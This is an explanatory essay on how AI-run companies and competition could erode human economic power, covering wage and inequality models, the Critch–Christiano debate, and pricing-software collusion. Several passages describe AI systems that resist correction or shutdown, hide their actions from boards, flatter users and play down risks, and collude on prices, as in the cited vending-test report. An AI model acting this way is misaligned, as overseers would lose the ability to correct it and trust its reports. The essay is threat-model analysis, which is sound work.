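Delaware, where 68% of the Fortune 500 companies were incorporated in 2022, is considering a draft law that would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company", with an AI agent as manager and no need for directors or employees. Each company would need one member to supply its capital, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the law firm Fasken. The member would generally not be liable for the company's debts, except in cases such as fraud or a failure to keep the company adequately funded. Companies would first operate in a 30-month trial under a committee of state officials and would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. The legislature could take up the draft in January 2027.

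The member can itself be a company, so the rule alone doesn't guarantee that a person ultimately owns the firm. Most critics have focused on liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried that it would outsource liability, according to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, replied that the aim is to define where liability falls.

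Argentina's government has proposed a "non-human corporation" that could have no human shareholders. President Javier Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times in June 2026, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari answered him there. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) recounts the exchange. Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial and political system, with no human to hold accountable, since the threat of prison would not deter a machine. Milei replied that personhood would make such firms easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. In a statement published by the Presidencia de la Nación, the government adds that the riskier these firms are, the more important it is to know which assets belong to them.

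The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that Argentina's bill keeps a human answerable for the firm's debts, which helps the firm's creditors. But if the firm has no shareholders, nobody is entitled to its profits, so the argument that automated firms must enrich people no longer applies to it.

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, and his co-authors (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would tie the AI systems' actions to a human owner and hold the computing power they need, so the systems would have something to lose in a lawsuit. People would keep their legal claim to the company and could keep its income, but they would give up day-to-day control.

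### Income when machines do the work

If people did remain the owners, how much they received would depend mainly on what they owned. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, models what would happen to wages once computers could do every kind of work. He values work by the computing power it saves. The amount of computing needed to replicate an hour of a nurse's work would set her hourly wage, because hiring her frees the computers for something else.

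In the simplest version of his model, where computers do at least some of every kind of work, the economy's output is

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the total computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). The number of people limits H, while Q keeps growing, so the share falls towards zero.

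Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all of today's computers. At the lower figure, the brains of five billion workers perform a total of 5 × 10^25 operations per second, so computing would have to grow 50,000-fold to match them. If it then grew another 100-fold, labour's share of income would be about 1%.

Workers can still earn good wages when their share of a huge economy is tiny. Restrepo argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, work as people do today and produce more than they were earning outside it. Such a gain can't exist in a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

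Restrepo admits that the argument fails if production also needs another scarce resource, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But some people own no land and so would collect no rent from it.

Suppose a landlord and a farmhand produce a harvest worth $100, of which the farmhand earns $60. A solar company then offers the landlord $90 for the field. The landlord will now rent it out for farming only for at least $90, which leaves the farmhand no more than $10. Their combined income is still $100, as Restrepo's argument requires, but the farmhand may no longer be able to buy food.

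Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Capital needed workers to use it, so as it accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Once robots can do the workers' part, accumulating capital no longer has this effect, and its share of income heads towards 100%.

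They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75, well above the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. They expect an even higher figure because company shares, which have a Gini above 0.9, would gain most from automation. Small investors would also miss some of the best opportunities, because private companies now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

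A few people would own every firm in this world. This concentration would at least reduce the problem that Berle and Means described, since somebody who owns half a company has good reason to watch it closely. The firms might then serve their owners faithfully, while everybody else would depend on the owners' generosity or on taxes.

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both of the essay's main claims, that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to limit inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he complains that the argument is hard to follow because it involves so many questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Wear matters because owners can't spend the money that replaces worn-out machines. If capital earned 90% of output but half of output went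 to replacing machines, owners would have 40% left to spend and workers 10%, so labour's share of spendable income would be 20%.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, doubts that such a world could last. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI dominates everything while property law stays stable. He also expects people to create new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farm jobs disappeared. Restrepo's model allows for new work, but wages in it can't exceed the cost of having a computer do the job. Restrepo does think hospitality and live performance may stay human. Thompson's point about property law is harder to answer, and unstable property law would threaten the rich as well as the poor.

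### People who own nothing

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42% held no shares. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in housing. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots, and rich investors are unlikely to want it. A family that sold its few shares to pay a hospital bill could probably never earn enough to buy them back.

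Supporting these people could take only a small share of output. If workers now earn 60% of output and the economy grew 20-fold, a tax of 3% of the new output would replace all of today's wages. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to be easier than today as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters may see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

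The hard part would be collecting the tax, because if one country raises it, investors can build their next factories somewhere else. When capital earns 5% a year, investors need around a decade of reinvesting abroad to hold twice as much there as at home, but if it earned 100% they could do it within a year. Automated factories would also need no local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a tax together, though they admit that cooperation would be harder than it is now.

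Poor countries would be in the worst position. Since about 1950 they have on average grown faster than rich ones by giving their workers better equipment, and that advantage ends when equipment can run without workers. A poor country's government would also have few local owners to tax. Natural resources wouldn't make up the difference soon, because they earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

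People who live on public payments do not own the source of their income, so a government can cut it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Shares that citizens owned outright would be harder to take away, although some people would sell them. Trammell and Patel suggest a legal limit on how fast people may spend such assets.

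### Losing power and still gaining

Some optimists accept that people will lose most of their economic power but still expect them to do well. The European aristocracy lost its dominance during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats still lived comfortably, and most other people eventually became better off. Retired people live on savings and pensions without working. Every individual is much weaker than the rest of society, yet most people don't expect their neighbours to rob them, because the law protects them. AI systems with their own goals could trade with people in the same way, and people would pay with income from rent and dividends instead of wages. Some also argue that if AI systems can have welfare, their success should matter too.

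This view is based on David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But a person who has only labour to sell can gain from trade and still earn too little to live on, as the farmhand might. The optimists' view therefore depends on people owning land, shares or other assets when the change begins and keeping them afterwards. Courts and police would have to continue enforcing people's property rights even when automated firms could make much more money from the same land and the owners had nothing else to bargain with.

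Automated firms would have some reason to respect property. They couldn't trade without enforceable contracts, and a firm that seized its shareholders' assets might worry its other partners. Alexander hoped that such companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth.

A legal system can protect powerful people from one another without protecting people who have little power. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887, when the US Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots, and about 48 million in 1934. The government sold much of the land as surplus, and many owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Most of these losses happened under laws that the owners had little power to change.

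Property rights also protect only what somebody owns. In Critch's story, people run short of farmland, drinking water and oxygen. A farmer with a secure title can refuse to sell a field, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so firms could use up its oxygen without buying it from anyone.

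## Whether it can happen with every system aligned

Step 5 of the argument is that automated firms could do this kind of harm even if every AI system inside them was trying to do what its owner wanted. Researchers have disputed this step more than any other, starting in the replies to Critch's 2021 post.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI, asked why a company in the production web would aim to maximise production if it was acting for its shareholders. Shareholders care about production for what it brings them. An aligned firm would also automate, trade at high speed and reinvest most of its earnings, but it would still use the proceeds as its shareholders asked. Competition can explain why firms produce so much, but Christiano didn't see how it could stop the output from reaching their owners.

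Critch writes that the companies in his story follow "objectives misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence", which come from training that rewarded successful business practices. Christiano thought this meant the AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the story depended on misalignment even though it was supposed to work without it.

Christiano also asked what an aligned chief executive would do as the disaster approached. He expected it to explain the situation to the worried board, since the outcome would be bad for the company too. He argued that if food and oxygen were running short, AI systems acting for people would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity for the factories. He asked Critch to describe a decision where an aligned system would act differently.

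### Critch's reply

Critch replied with an account of how a board might give up its control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects decisions it dislikes. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that hold fewer win business, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead, and it obeys. Every board would be happier if all of them kept the meetings, but none will keep them alone, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so together.

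In this account, each AI keeps its board satisfied, given the competition its company faces, but the companies together drift away from what people need. Critch therefore prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He argued that researchers will improve alignment but won't guarantee perfection, and that it is dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 in 10^44, which is effectively zero. He also expected companies to deploy AI systems as soon as the systems were reliable enough to give their owners an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in a world full of similar systems.

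Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he thought this system was far from aligned. He considered an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps the board content from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants, if it takes someone's property and won't return it on request, or if it behaves well only when somebody can check. Engineers who had made no progress on alignment would build systems like these.

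Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about the word "misaligned." Critch was willing to apply it to his companies, and Christiano agreed that an aligned system won't automatically be good at bargaining with others. But they also disagreed about a factual question, whether the board could regain control. If the board can restart the meetings and the AI complies, the board chose every loss and can reverse it. If the AI would resist or hide what it had done, Christiano's label, "misaligned," fits.

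Critch's story has to move from the first condition to the second, because by the end nobody can stop the companies. In version 1c, governments hesitate partly because so many people depend on the companies to survive, which could happen even if every machine obeyed. But they also expect a civil war against the companies. It is hard to call a company nearly aligned if it fights its own country to stay open, unless its owners ordered it to fight.

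The amount of work a check takes also matters. If a few people can check an AI chief executive in a couple of days, a board that has skipped the meetings can catch up with little effort. If checking takes almost as much human effort as building the system did, few companies would pay for it, and an unchecked system could be very far from what its owner wants. Checks may well get harder as the systems become more capable.

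As a second mechanism, Critch expected companies to reach deals on simple goals, such as producing more, but not on complicated ones, such as protecting people. The parts of each company that were good at making deals would then grow at the expense of the rest. Christiano asked for an example. American and Chinese widget makers could make more widgets if they shared all their know-how, but an American firm that gave its know-how away would lose to one that sold it, and selling it also serves the American owners best. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Such a deal is possible, but it would benefit both sets of owners, so it doesn't show how owners lose out.

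Two further objections are about competition more than alignment. Christiano calculates that those who save slightly less than their rivals lose influence very slowly, and Carl Shulman thinks governments would step in before extinction.

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later described the case without settling what "aligned" means. Their 2023 taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI sorts cases mainly by who is responsible. It places the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", the first of six types, which covers harm from AI that many people create and nobody in particular is accountable for. The other five cover effects that turn out bigger or worse than the developers expected, harm that developers knowingly ignore, and the use of AI as a weapon by criminals or by states. The taxonomy separates the production web from these other risks, but it doesn't establish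 that the harm would remain if engineers fixed every system.

Critch had also listed a case by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts as an example of aligned systems leading people to sacrifice long-term values. In it, a man named Bob gets a thriving business and an AI gets the future. But Grace wrote that this outcome required both that Bob misuse the AI and that the AI be misaligned. Her case shows how misuse and misalignment can combine, but it doesn't show that the outcome can happen without misalignment.

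### When small losses multiply

Critch's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a long chain of decisions in which each one starts from the result of the last and loses a little more. Many business decisions aren't linked this way. If an AI makes a million purchases of $100 each and wastes a hundredth of a percent of every one, it wastes $10,000 out of $100 million, which is still a hundredth of a percent.

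Some errors also cancel. If each of a million purchases is off by $1, and is as likely to be too cheap as too expensive, the total will typically be off by about $1,000. If every error goes the same way, the total is off by $1 million. A bias from training is therefore much more worrying than random mistakes of the same size.

Losses multiply when each AI sets the goals for its successor, but a company would probably go through dozens of generations, not a million. If each generation preserves 99.99% of the previous one's aim, 99.5% of the original is left after 50 generations. If each preserves only 98%, about 36% is left. Critch's worry is reasonable in this case, but it depends on each generation losing much more than 0.01%.

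Corrections limit the loss even over a long chain of decisions. Suppose each decision loses 0.01% of the remaining match between the company's conduct and the board's wishes, and each board meeting repairs half of the gap. With a meeting after every 1,000 decisions, the match settles at about 83% just before each meeting and 91% just after it. With a meeting after every 10,000 decisions, it settles at about 23% before and 61% after. The match would end up near zero only if the board stopped meeting altogether. This supports Critch's story better than the millionth-power calculation does, because the boards in his story give up the corrections that limit the losses.

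A meeting can fix only the problems the directors notice, and AI checkers that share blind spots do little to help them notice more. If three independent checkers each miss one serious error in ten, all three will miss about one in a thousand. If the three are identical, they may still miss one in ten. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that people watching such a group can't easily tell a shared failure from real agreement, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion and none reports a problem.

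### Economies that need people

Critch's boards know what they want but stop insisting on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose the means to insist on what they want. They apply the word "aligned" to economies and governments as well as to AI. They call an economy aligned to the degree that it gives people what those people want, and think today's economies do this fairly well for two reasons.

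People steer the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The economy also serves people without anyone having to design it that way, because firms need workers and customers. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the buyers can pay for it mainly because they do useful work for others. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP.

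If AI did the work, people would lose this second protection, and the first would weaken with it. A strike costs an employer nothing if it doesn't need the workers. A boycott matters little when households account for a small share of sales, and an industry that people refuse to work in could use AI systems instead. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. People might stay rich but control less and less of what the economy does, or automated firms might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities. Either could happen without any AI system seeking power. The researchers conclude that aligning each system with its developer's intentions would not be enough.

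Kulveit and colleagues argue for this mostly by reasoning. They acknowledge that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it missing, and the statistics come from an economy that does need people. States that live on oil revenue are perhaps the nearest comparison, since they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway is a prosperous democracy, and every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

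Tom Davidson of Forethought is not persuaded by the economic part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could keep making copies until wages only covered the cost of running them, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. Governments could tax anything above that. He expects economic power to end up with a small group of people, which he considers a serious but different danger.

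Davidson also doubts that this small group would lose power in turn. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If engineers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers would warn these people that their competition was leading to catastrophe, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

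Davidson thinks partial alignment might not last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. Systems that were good enough to make progress would make their successors better aligned, while systems too badly misaligned to help would bring back the familiar problem of AI working against people. This argument assumes that somebody keeps paying for the research. He acknowledges that partial alignment might persist, for example because people stop caring whether their AI is truthful.

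A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Davidson that the scenario assumes only that AI is "aligned" in the common sense of doing what its developer wants and resolving conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the state as an institution, top officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how it is spent.

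Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. The comparison may therefore fit a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

Davidson's critics had a stronger point about savings. A worker who loses all her savings to theft or a change in the law can still earn a living, but a pensioner may not be able to. If everyone lived on investments, a single bad law could do permanent damage, and people would rely much more on the state's protection.

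Another co-author described a case that he thought needed no misalignment. A leader might accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves his domain to an AI. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others, because even someone who cares about the distant future needs power now to influence it. Davidson asked why the leader wouldn't choose an AI that would continue to represent his interests. The co-author answered that this option might not be available, since "reality can also just be unfriendly to you".

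Davidson then built the best version of the scenario he could, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, around 20 companies sell AI systems that were not designed to seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell those, and the few truthful systems lose buyers because their warnings sound like insults. People get a tiny part of the value the systems produce, and most come to believe this is fine. Each system gives its user what the user asks for today, though Christiano would presumably say that this isn't enough to make it aligned. Davidson still judged the scenario unlikely, partly because companies would have good reasons to want truthful AI for their own staff.

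### Ten companies and one aquifer

Companies can also harm one another without flattery or deception. Suppose ten automated companies pump water from the same aquifer and each earns $20 million a year. A company that pumps faster earns an extra $3 million, but the water level falls, and each of the ten must then pay $1 million more for deeper wells.

| How many of the other nine pump fast | Profit if this company holds back | Profit if it pumps fast |
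|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $22 million |
| Four | $16 million | $18 million |
| All nine | $11 million | $13 million |

Pumping fast earns a company $2 million more, whatever the others do. An AI that served its owner perfectly would recommend it, so all ten companies would pump fast and each would earn $13 million instead of $20 million. Aligning the AI better with its owner wouldn't prevent this. Even if the AI predicted the outcome and explained it, the owner would still tell it to pump fast, because holding back alone would cut the company's profit to $11 million.

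An agreement would help. If the companies put meters on their wells and charged a fine of more than $2 million for pumping fast, nobody would gain by breaking the agreement. Not every company has to join. Four companies that held back would earn $14 million each, even if the other six kept pumping fast. But those six would earn $17 million each, so each company would rather let others hold back.

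AI agents could make such deals easier, because they can negotiate cheaply and watch the meters all day, but they would still have to trust each other. In Davidson's scenario, an AI must inspect another's code and training data to verify that it will keep its word, and the other side refuses because the inspector might pass on its secrets. The companies would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right. A company with old, shallow wells might demand a larger share than the others would accept.

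Even a perfect agreement protects only the parties to it. Suppose a village also drinks from the aquifer. The ten owners have a reason to leave the village enough water only if it has legal rights, political influence or something to sell. Well-aligned agents could therefore rescue their owners and still dry up the village's wells.

The example shows that companies can jointly cause harm even when every AI obeys its owner, which Christiano wouldn't deny. It doesn't show that the harm can grow until the owners can't stop it, because these owners lose 35% of their profits but still control their pumps.

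Critch tells a story with the same structure and much higher stakes, which he calls a "flash war". Two countries each build a system to detect any attack and respond by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. The faulty system has no goal of its own, and the other does exactly what its government ordered. More reliable detectors would make such an accident less likely, but the two governments created the danger by choosing to threaten each other this way.

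### Agents bargaining for people

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Customers wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The agents could search, send messages, propose orders and pay.

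A purchase counted only if it included everything the customer had asked for. The researchers valued a complete order at twice the average price of its items and subtracted what the customer paid. They told the customers' agents to meet every requirement at the lowest price. They ran each test five times and compared the totals with the best possible result.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that best result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the extras. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to do as little reasoning as possible, so its result may understate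 what it can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. In a real market, restaurants would have a strong reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food, although no customer wants that and nobody planned it. But the cause is a flaw in each customer's agent, which engineers could fix without any agreement between companies. Bansal and colleagues used fixed, synthetic data, and the simulated businesses couldn't invest or expand, so the test shows how a common flaw can distort a market but not how firms might escape their owners' control.

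Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar trial with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each of them an agent with a budget of $100. The agents then bargained on Slack for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard he already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

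Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one version. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On average, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

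The employees with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is exactly fair, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The participants were volunteers and most items were cheap, and people might look harder at a bad deal on a house. But owners can't correct losses they don't notice, and in Anthropic's trial people lost about a fifth of the typical price without complaining, even though every agent was working for its own user.

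### Programs that keep prices high

Economists have studied unintended joint outcomes for longer in pricing software, which usually serves its owner well at customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and learned which responses to its rival's prices earned the most over time. The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

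The pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn, and the effect was weaker but still present with more sellers. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is also how human cartels hold together. But they needed a very long time to learn this, and a real market might change too much in the meantime.

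Language models need less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit in a similar market, and the agents soon reached prices above the competitive level. The instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in their wording affected how high prices went. An owner could therefore raise prices across a whole market by choosing a phrase that seemed harmless.

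There is also some evidence from real businesses. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. This pattern fits the simulations, though the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some.

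AI agents have also colluded openly. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a version of its vending test in which several agents compete, each told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals, and they went along with it. The agent was following its instructions closely, but real companies that agreed on prices this way would be breaking the law.

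Prosecutors have a harder case when software settles on high prices without any such proposal. US law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and rivals that watch and respond to each other's prices haven't made one. Two owners could each buy a program, tell it to maximize long-run profit and never contact each other. Their customers would pay more, and the owners might not know why their profits were high.

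## Why competition might drive it, and what could stop it

A fine on fast pumping would save the ten companies' aquifer, and a change in the law could cover software that learns to keep prices high. Step 6 of the argument is that competition pushes firms towards an economy that leaves people out, and that no government, court or agreement among owners takes comparable action to stop it.

### Walkers on the way to a restaurant

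Critch explains his term "robust agent-agnostic process" with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because the group recovers from disturbances. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is *agent-agnostic* because it hardly matters who does which job. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and different people may take the lead before the group arrives.

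Critch suspects that aligning or closing one company in an automated economy might achieve little, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all companies compete. Similarly, it may be easier to talk a whole group of friends out of going to a restaurant than to keep one of them from going with the rest. A robust process also needs something that corrects deviations, which Critch calls a control loop. In his story, the control loop is the loss of business, since a company that keeps slower human managers loses orders until it automates or closes.

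The versions of his story differ in who moves first. In 1b, software first writes code from engineers' plain-language instructions, then replaces the engineers, including some chief technology officers. Later, one company builds software that decides what to make next and directs the coding programs. By the end, both the engineers and the managers are gone.

In scenario 1c, the banks automate too and governments still receive reports, but oversight fails because countries compete. Some require less reporting to attract the companies, and their exports and incomes boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. Calls for a shutdown fail because it would mean civil war.

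In 1d the first movers are decentralised organisations, run by free bargaining software that a company releases to promote its new digital currency. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One of them buys property firms and hires about 100,000 carpenters, who build 10,000 free houses a day. Homeowners whose houses lose value receive cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. In the second year, factories that build other factories start to cover the Earth. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. If each took up a hectare and none ran out of materials, they would cover all the world's land in about two weeks. Binder's automated economy, which uses present manufacturing methods, takes about a year to double, so 1d depends on machines far better than any that engineers can build now.

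Critch wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement is not evidence that the order of events matters little. A real test would be whether firms that hold back from automation lose so much business that they automate too. One reader who admired the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Big companies can stay inefficient for decades, and customers sometimes turn against a firm that replaces its staff.

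A robust process can also protect people. Critch endorses a proposal for private regulators to compete to supply rules for AI, so that oversight would keep improving no matter which regulator was ahead.

### Why one firm doesn't hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper from March 2026, models the pressure on a single firm. When a firm replaces a worker, the worker has less to spend, and all the firms together lose sales. Call that loss ℓ. If N firms compete for the same customers, the firm that replaced the worker bears only ℓ/N of it. A competing firm therefore starts to automate once the cost saving, s, exceeds ℓ/N, whereas firms that cooperated would wait until s exceeded ℓ. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the shares of work that they automate are:

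competing firms: (s − ℓ/N)/k

cooperating firms: (s − ℓ)/k

Here k is how far the saving from replacing a worker must exceed the lost sales a firm counts before the firm automates all its work. Suppose that k is $40,000, that replacing a worker saves $22,000, and that each lost job reduces the combined sales of ten firms by $20,000. Each competing firm counts only its own $2,000 share of the lost sales and automates half its work. If the ten firms acted together, they would count the full $20,000 and automate 5%. A tax of $18,000 on each automated job would make the competing firms choose 5% too.

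Competing firms in this model automate more than is good even for themselves, so aligned AI wouldn't prevent it. Firms that cooperated would hold back, because the workers they replace would have less to spend on their products. But if firms sold only to one another, they would lose no sales by replacing workers (ℓ would be zero), and firms that cooperated perfectly would automate as fast as firms that competed.

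### How quickly cautious owners fall behind

The pressure on owners who spend some of their earnings depends on how much they spend and how fast everyone else is growing. In his exchange with Critch, Christiano supposed that the average saver reinvests 99% of income while one person reinvests 95%. He said that person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

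Christiano's figure is a little too high for the simplest model, in which wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share falls to about 0.69 of what it was. His estimate fits better if people set aside a fraction of everything they own, instead of a fraction of their income, each time the economy doubles. The share then falls to about 0.58 of what it was.

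Christiano thought this loss was too slow to matter. Taxes usually move far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little, and wars have taken even more. The person in his example also ends up thousands of times richer. But the loss is slow only relative to growth, so it would happen sooner if the economy grew faster. A 10,000-fold expansion is a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 300 years at 3% growth a year and about 16 years if the economy doubled every 1.2 years.

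*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. One does so, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about 2.2 times as much as the second. Binder concludes that firms, states or individuals could outgrow less aggressive rivals within a few years.

Both examples use the same arithmetic. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth. If one reinvests everything and grows at rate g, and the other reinvests a fraction s, the second has e^(−(1−s)gt) times the first's wealth after t years. Christiano's person saves 4 percentage points less than the average, and Binder's second country saves 50 points less than the first. The table applies this formula with Binder's rate of g = 0.80.

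| Fraction reinvested | Own growth over ten years | Wealth relative to the rival after two years | Wealth relative to the rival after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,750-fold | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 2,000-fold | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 600-fold | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 55-fold | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Owners who spend 5% would keep most of their influence for a decade even in an economy that grew this fast, while owners who spend half would lose nearly all of it. No economy on Earth could keep up that pace for ten years, so the last column shows the direction of the change better than its size.

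Owners can also put off their spending. Christiano cited an argument by Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks, about civilisations racing to settle other galaxies. A civilisation that wants its people to live well can expand as fast as one that cares only about expansion, if it waits to pursue good lives until nothing is left to claim. Carrying the instructions to do this might slow its probes by a trillionth. A reader replied that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control, and Shulman answered that it is easier to program a probe to be patient than to find a patient person.

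### The cost of keeping people alive and well

People can't put off eating, so the cautious side has to pay something from the start. Supporting 8 billion people at $10,000 each would cost $80 trillion a year, about 60% of world output in 2021, which Shulman put at a little over $130 trillion. The same support would take 6% of an economy ten times larger and 0.6% of one a hundred times larger.

A state that spends a fixed amount on its citizens each year falls behind a rival that spends nothing on them, but only up to a point. Suppose that two states each have $10 trillion a year to reinvest, and one of them spends $2 trillion a year on food, housing and medicine for its citizens. Its economy falls to about 80% of its rival's size and then stays near that ratio, because $2 trillion has become a trivial share of output. If citizens instead received a fifth of output every year, their state's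 economy would be down to 20% of its rival's size after ten years at Binder's rate and would still be falling behind. A competitive economy could therefore afford a generous fixed standard of living, and even one that rose slowly, but giving people a constant share of output would leave it far behind.

Supporting people would be expensive at first. Critch agreed that it would cost little in the long run, but he disputed the claim that neglecting people would bring only a tiny advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture comes to put efficiency first, in steps too small to alarm either culture's leaders. The subculture's automated companies give its culture an economic lead, and the other culture lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. Each advantage is too small to make regulators step in, but the advantages add up over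 time.

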